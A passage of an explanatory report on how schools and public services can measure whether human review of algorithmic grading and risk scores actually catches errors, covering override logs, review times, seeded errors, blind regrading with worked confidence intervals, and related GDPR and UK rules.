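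Among students who in fact had an 80% chance of graduating, the Wisconsin system gave White students scores of around 35% and non-White students scores closer to 60%. A district that helped the lowest scorers first would have put White students ahead of non-White students who were equally at risk. A counsellor who knew only her own students could not have detected this error, because detecting it took years of results from across the state.

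The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) told school districts in a letter that it was pausing the system from 12 October 2023 to explore tools that would better meet the needs of staff and students.

### Teachers who correct ChatGPT

Teachers have much more control when they use a chatbot to prepare their own lessons. In *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded seven mathematics teachers at six US schools as they used ChatGPT to rewrite problems from their seventh-grade curriculum around students' interests, such as sport, food and video games.

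The teachers produced 143 problems and sent 415 further prompts after their initial requests, or about three per problem. In 105 of these prompts, the teacher added or swapped a specific reference, such as the name of a video game. Another 64 dealt with unrealistic situations. One teacher changed a problem about buying curtain rods because seventh-graders don't buy them, and another asked that a driver obey the speed limit. Teachers also simplified the wording and sometimes removed material they considered unsuitable, including a problem that tracked a person's weight.

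Unlike radar tracks and trading logs, the recordings include the teachers' reasons, which they explained as they worked. But the number of prompts isn't an override rate, because some prompts asked for information, such as the price of a YouTube subscription, and others expressed a preference without correcting a mistake. A teacher might also need three prompts to fix one error.

The prompts don't show what the teachers missed either. Walkington and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers struggled to find mistakes in problems written by language models. They warn that involving a teacher doesn't guarantee that she will check the output or that her checks will work. The seven teachers in this study had two hours of training, were paid to take part and had researchers watching them, so they were probably more careful than usual.

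Students rated some of the finished problems from 1 to 5, and the average rating for interest was 2.46. Ratings seemed to be highest for problems that had taken three to five prompts, but the differences were small. Harder problems may have needed more prompts and appealed less to students, so the pattern doesn't show that more correction helped or hurt.

The researchers had ChatGPT's first drafts in the chat logs, but students saw only the finished versions, so the study could not compare their effects. Randomly giving some students the first draft and others the teacher's version would show whether the teacher's corrections made a difference. This would be much easier than testing a child-protection score, because a dull or unrealistic problem does little harm, provided someone removes unsuitable drafts first.

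Even if the corrections help, they take time. Each problem took about four minutes, so one new version of a ten-problem assignment would take about 40. The researchers had hoped teachers would make four versions for different interests, but soon found this unworkable. According to EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom*, Walkington said that adapting the output took no less effort after three years, even with training.

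Some teachers also use AI to grade. One in Texas told The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* that she thought she had used it to score a practice essay, partly to show students what kind of evaluator they would face on the state test. To measure her influence on such grades, a school would have to keep both the AI's original grade and her final one. To learn whether her changes were right, it would also need a grade from another teacher who had seen neither.

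## Proposed indicators for public services and schools

A school that uses a machine to grade essays can compare the machine's scores with the teachers' final ones, but this shows only how often teachers changed a score. Regulators, researchers and a teachers' union have proposed other ways to make human review effective. Some would give people more power over the machine, and others would test how people use that power.

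### What the law asks

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them significantly (quoted in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office).

An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding whether to lend (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). The court treated the score itself as the decision because, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), the German court that referred the case had found that banks drew "strongly" on the score and that a low one led to refusal "in almost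 all cases".

"Almost all" describes an acceptance rate, but the court didn't attach a number to it, and the phrase covers only low scores. Suppose a bank refuses 950 of 1,000 low scorers and, for its own reasons, 400 of 1,000 high scorers. It has followed the score in 78% of all cases, which sounds fairly independent, but in 95% of low-score cases.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people depend on a score. The judge in Dane County, for example, would have agreed with the risk tool about 70% of the time without seeing it. An organisation that wants to stay outside Article 22 also has a reason to keep its acceptance rate down, which it could do with a few pointless overrides.

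Britain changed its version of the rule on 5 February 2026, when new Articles 22A to 22D took effect, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new articles generally allow automated decisions with safeguards, whereas the old article prohibited them with narrow exceptions. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The provisions for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), contain the same phrase.

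The ICO published draft guidance on the phrase for consultation on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. The reviewer should do this for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks. The guidance lists awarding grades as something that may significantly affect people.

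If a British exam board scored essays as Texas does, with people rescoring about 28% of answers, the scores for the other 72% would probably count as solely automated decisions. This could still be legal, but the safeguards listed in ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) would apply, including information about the decision and ways to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Supplying the data for a decision doesn't count as human involvement, so the rankings that teachers in England submitted in 2020 probably wouldn't count, although they determined which students got which grades.

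People can also be involved in only some of the decisions within a process. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs the successful candidate's answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, which include systems for grading and school admissions. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 in education and 2 August 2028 in regulated products such as machinery.

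None of these laws sets a minimum override rate, review time or catch rate, so each organisation has to decide for itself what is enough. Unsurprisingly, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Rights and records

In *Keeping classrooms human-centered* (2026), the California Federation of Teachers (CFT), a union, calls for laws that give school staff enough time to review an algorithm's decisions and the right to reject or change them without retaliation. It cites Oklahoma's Senate Bill 1734 as an inspiration. As the union quotes it, the law bans AI as the "primary basis" for grading, discipline or placement, and requires an educator or authorised employee to review AI outputs before use.

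Brookings' *Making AI work for schools*, a commentary from an American think tank, recommends that a teacher or administrator approve the output at each critical step, such as issuing a grade or flagging a student as at risk. It also calls for a public inventory of algorithms, audit trails that let people trace and overturn decisions, and decision logs that districts keep for at least five years.

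These demands for authority and records would be useful, because a teacher can't correct a grade she has no power to change, and nobody can check her corrections later without a record. But a complete audit trail wouldn't prove that she had reviewed the grades, because a teacher who approved every grade without reading it would leave one too.

Evidence suggests that approval is a weak safeguard. Brookings cites a randomised experiment in which teachers were more likely to let serious grading errors stand when researchers attributed them to an AI than when they attributed the same errors to a person. In *TechDispatch #2/2025*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no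 more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Brookings mostly proposes ways to measure the tool itself. A district would run a pilot, have an independent evaluator audit it for 8 to 12 weeks, then try the tool on perhaps 5% of students. It would adopt the tool everywhere only after two successive positive evaluations. These evaluations could show whether students learn more when teachers use the tool. To measure what the teachers' review adds, the district would also need a group of students who received the machine's output unreviewed, at least on work where a mistake would do little harm.

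### Proposals that measure the reviewer

The EDPS defines effective oversight by its "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Gaube and colleagues similarly define it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and machine so that together they do better than either would alone.

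The EDPS suggests that auditors examine how much operators depend on the system and whether operators should record their own judgement before seeing its output. It also suggests reviewing samples of decisions, having a second person decide independently, testing operators' attention and collecting appeals. It calls for standard metrics of human oversight but doesn't supply them.

Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that public agencies should test whether staff can still detect failures after using a system repeatedly. In his research, systems that gave people direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and people missed even obvious errors when the answers later became wrong. If he is right, testing reviewers in their first week with a system would overstate how well they will detect failures in their second year.

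The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, comes closest to a working checklist. It recommends that organisations log overrides with reasons and document how they sample decisions. They should also document the accuracy they expect and the error they will tolerate, but they choose both figures themselves.

None of these documents sets a numerical standard for schools. An exam board or school district may have adopted its own, but neither Brookings nor the union cites one.

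### Override logs with reasons

The log that the ICO asks for takes little effort to keep, and the reasons recorded in it make it much more useful than a count alone. If ten teachers write that the machine gave full marks to essays on the wrong topic, the school can check those essays and report the fault.

Explaining an override takes effort, so requiring reasons only for disagreement encourages teachers to agree. If each explanation takes a minute, a teacher who changes 100 scores spends 100 minutes on explanations that a teacher who accepts every score avoids. Teachers can also save time by picking the vaguest reason on a menu, as loan officers can.

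In 2019 the ICO wanted monitoring reports to identify reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The second condition matters because if a school flags teachers for agreement alone, they can avoid being flagged by changing a few scores by one point. The EDPS makes a similar distinction in discussing an audit of VioGén, which found that Spanish police followed the tool's risk assessments in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this might reflect trust in the tool, but also raises questions about whether the officers exercised independent judgement.

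The log also leaves out people who refuse to use an automated system. The California union reports that a school district in Salinas paid $107,350 for a pilot of CoGrader, an AI grading tool. Teachers judged its scores less accurate than their own, some declined to use it, and the district didn't renew the contract. The union gives no accuracy figures and has an interest in the outcome. But if its account is right, teachers affected every future grade by helping to end the contract, which a log of changed scores would not show.

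### Review time

If an essay takes two minutes to read and a teacher approves its score after five seconds, she hasn't read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that she has, because she may have left the essay open while doing something else. In the programming experiment with hidden defects, people who found the defect took longer on average. But if a school rewarded long review times, teachers would soon produce them whether or not they read the essays.

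An average review time doesn't show how a reviewer divides her time between cases. Suppose the ICO's hiring manager spends 10 minutes on each of 20 promising candidates and two seconds on each of the 180 she rejects. Her average is about a minute per candidate, although almost everyone who was turned down received no real review. The organisation should report review times separately for each outcome.

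In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's likely weaknesses. Someone who skipped 60 answers and spent almost a minute on each of the other 22 would average the same time per answer as someone who glanced at all 82, and might well catch more errors.

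When reviewers have too little time, management is often at fault. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many processed notices without proper review. A record of review times could have supported a complaint about those targets. Review time may therefore be more useful for judging workloads than for judging individual reviewers.

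### Comparing reviewers and asking for second decisions

If a school district assigns essays to reviewers at random, each reviewer should see about the same share of machine errors. Large differences in the reviewers' override rates then suggest that some are too ready or too reluctant to intervene. Small differences can easily be due to chance. If two reviewers each check 500 essays and both tend to change 3% of scores, one could easily change 12 and the other 18.

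The comparison can't show which reviewer is right, and reviewers can defeat it by agreeing to change about the same number of scores. It would also fail to flag a group in which nobody ever changes a score.

A second decision is more informative when the person making it has not seen the first. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) distinguishes two versions of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people check the same case. In the sequential version, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel version, neither knows what the other decided, so their agreement is better evidence.

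A school can record the teacher's own score for each essay before she sees the machine's, as experimenters do. This needs only one person, but her first score has no consequences, so a busy teacher could enter the same middling score for every essay and wait for the machine's score. If she grades carefully instead, the machine saves her no time.

### Appeals

Appeals expose errors that reviewers missed, and the people affected often know something the reviewers didn't. The EDPS recommends clear appeal procedures and anonymous ways to report errors and bias, partly because patterns in these reports can reveal faults that harm particular groups.

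The share of appeals that succeed is still a poor measure of the original reviewers because people choose which grades to challenge, as they did with the Dallas rescores. An organisation can also reduce the number of successful appeals by making appeals expensive or slow, by sending them to someone who nearly always supports the first decision, or by correcting grades informally without recording an appeal.

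A school could also regrade a random sample of the grades that nobody appealed. If 30% of appealed grades and 2% of the others turn out to be wrong, students are more likely to appeal wrong grades than correct ones. If the two rates are similar, many students with wrong grades are probably not appealing.

### Planting errors: the airport model

Airport X-ray screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. Threat image projection inserts realistic but fake threats into the images of bags at unpredictable intervals. The screener has to respond, and the software then shows whether she caught the threat. Because these cases are seeded, the software can calculate her catch rate.

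The EDPS recommends seeding to keep operators attentive in jobs where errors are rare, and says the feedback helps screeners learn. Its account shows that seeding can work as part of a routine job, but it doesn't give detection rates with and without seeding, so it can't show how many more real threats screeners find. A direct test would turn seeding on at randomly chosen checkpoints and have undercover testers carry dummy weapons through checkpoints with and without it.

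Seeding also changes the performance it measures. A screener who sees several fictional guns a week has more reason to expect one than a screener who has never seen a gun at work, so she may stop more bags. That is probably good for security, but her catch rate applies only while the seeding continues. She may also get better at spotting the software's pictures without getting better at spotting real weapons, particularly if the inserted images look slightly artificial.

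A school could seed a grading system by deliberately giving some essays the wrong score. A missed seed would do more harm than at an airport, where the threat isn't real, so the software has to correct any false score the teacher misses before the student sees it. Old essays would avoid this problem, but they would suit central scorers better, because a teacher who knows her students would probably notice a stranger's essay.

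The catch rate depends largely on how hard the planted errors are to spot. In the programming experiment, catch rates for planted defects ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. A school could inflate its figure by planting obvious errors, such as a zero for an excellent essay, and then report that teachers catch almost all errors. Schools should instead plant errors like those they have found in the machine's real output and report the catch rate for each kind separately. They should also count how often reviewers change scores known to be right, since a reviewer who rejects every score would catch every planted error.

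Each reviewer sees few seeds. If a teacher catches 12 of 20, her catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. Pooling 1,000 seeds from 50 such teachers would give an interval of about 57% to 63% for the group's catch rate. That is precise enough to judge the review process, but it is little help in judging any one teacher.

The ICO toolkit includes a related test called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. Repeating this test every few months would also show whether people become less alert as they get used to a system, a question Spatola raises.

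### Regrading 500 essays

In a hypothetical example, a machine scores 10,000 essays, and teachers review the scores and change 300 of them. The override rate is 3%.

The school district picks 500 of the essays at random and asks experienced graders to score them again, without seeing the machine's score or the teacher's. It treats the new scores as correct. The table shows the results, with estimates for all 10,000 essays in brackets.

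| | Machine wrong | Machine right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher changed the score | 10 (200) | 5 (100) | 15 (300) |
| Teacher left the score | 30 (600) | 455 (9,100) | 485 (9,700) |
| Total | 40 (800) | 460 (9,200) | 500 (10,000) |

Without the teachers, about 800 scores would have been wrong. They corrected 200 of these but changed 100 correct scores to wrong ones, leaving about 700 wrong. Their catch rate is 25%, their override precision is 67%, and their net effect is 100 fewer errors.

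These estimates are less precise than they look, because the sample contains only 40 machine errors and 15 changed scores.

| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors in 10,000 essays | 800 | 580 to 1,070 |
| Catch rate | 25% | 13% to 41% |
| Override precision | 67% | 38% to 88% |
| Net effect (errors removed) | 100 | −70 to 230 |

The last row comes from the formula *K* × (2*P* − 1), with *K* = 300 overrides and the two ends of the interval for the precision *P*. The sample can't rule out that the teachers made the scores slightly worse. Even if their changes were no better than coin tosses, a sample of 15 would include 10 or more good ones about 15% of the time.

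The district can do better by regrading all 300 changed scores and a random 500 of the 9,700 unchanged ones. Regrading every changed score removes sampling error from the precision and net effect. If 200 of the changes were right, 100 were wrong, and 31 of the 500 unchanged scores are wrong, the catch rate is again about 25%, but its interval shrinks to roughly 19% to 33%. This requires 800 regrades instead of 500. With a simple random sample, the district would need about 3,600 regrades to estimate the catch rate to within five percentage points.

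The EDPS recommends more sampling where the risk is high or the machine's confidence is low. This finds more errors per essay sampled, but the district then has to weight the results so that the error rate and the catch rate apply to all essays rather than just the difficult ones.

### Whether the regrader is right

Confidence intervals cover only the luck of the draw. They assume that the regraders are always right, which no experienced grader would claim.

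Suppose the regraders misgrade 4% of the essays that the machine scored correctly. About 19 of the 40 apparent machine errors would then be regrading mistakes, leaving about 21 real errors. All 10 of the teachers' corrections were plausibly among the real errors, because a teacher and a regrader had independently chosen the same score. If so, the true catch rate would be about 48%, and the measured rate of 25% would understate how well the teachers caught errors.

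Regrading can also hide errors. If the machine was trained on human graders' scores, it may reproduce their biases, such as a preference for long essays. A regrader with the same preference would confirm the machine's score and count a teacher's correction as a mistake.

If two people regraded each essay independently and a third settled disagreements, this would remove many simple mistakes but not a preference all three share. The district should also report the size of the errors. Two good graders can differ by one point, so changing a score from 4 to 5 may not correct anything, while changing one from 0 to 6 almost certainly does.

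### Objections

The most practical objection is workload. At five minutes each, 800 regrades take about 67 hours, and schools have little spare time. But reviewing all 10,000 scores at two minutes each takes 333 hours. If that review removes only 100 errors, as in the illustration, the district needs to know, because it might use the time better by reviewing only the essays on which the machine is least reliable. British organisations would have less freedom to do this, because under the ICO's draft any unreviewed decision would count as solely automated.

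Teachers also have reason to fear that a system for measuring oversight will be used to watch them. In the California union's poll of May 2026, 69% of members were concerned about supervisors using AI to monitor or evaluate them. The union reports that staff at one college district received reminders from Microsoft Teams to return to their desks when their laptop cameras detected no activity. A log of how many seconds teachers spend on each essay could make them feel watched in much the same way.

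In the same poll, 86% of members thought it important for the union to fight for safeguards that include mandatory human oversight. A school can satisfy both wishes by reporting results only for groups of teachers and keeping those results out of performance reviews. It would lose the chance to identify an unusually poor reviewer (a "rogue" in the ICO toolkit), but figures for individuals would often be too unreliable to use fairly. At the error rate in the illustration, a teacher who reviews 200 essays would see about 16 machine errors. If she caught 4, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 7% to 52%.

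A quota would do more harm than no measure. Suppose the district in the illustration requires an override rate of 5%, and the teachers meet it by changing another 200 scores at random. About 12 of those scores would have been wrong and 188 right. Even if every change to a wrong score corrected it, the teachers would go from removing 100 errors overall to adding 76. Targets for other measures have weaknesses too, because teachers can raise their catch rate by changing every doubtful score and their precision by changing only the most obvious mistakes. Reporting both measures, with no target for the number of changes, gives teachers less reason to do either.

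The hardest objection is that many school decisions have no single right answer. The EDPS accepts that some tasks have no objective truth to check against, and says operators then need guidance on what makes a decision good. For essays, graders can agree on a range of acceptable scores, and the district can count only scores outside that range as errors. This makes the measure less sensitive but avoids punishing teachers for reasonable disagreement.

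A range is little help when a machine recommends moving a student to a lower class and the teacher refuses. The teacher may know that the student's father has just died, and a second reviewer who sees only the file would call her decision a mistake. Giving the reviewer her written reasons would fix this, but the review would no longer be blind. The school could instead check whether her reasons are true and relevant, and whether other students in similar circumstances received the same treatment. This would show whether the teacher used her authority carefully and consistently, but it would not produce a catch rate.
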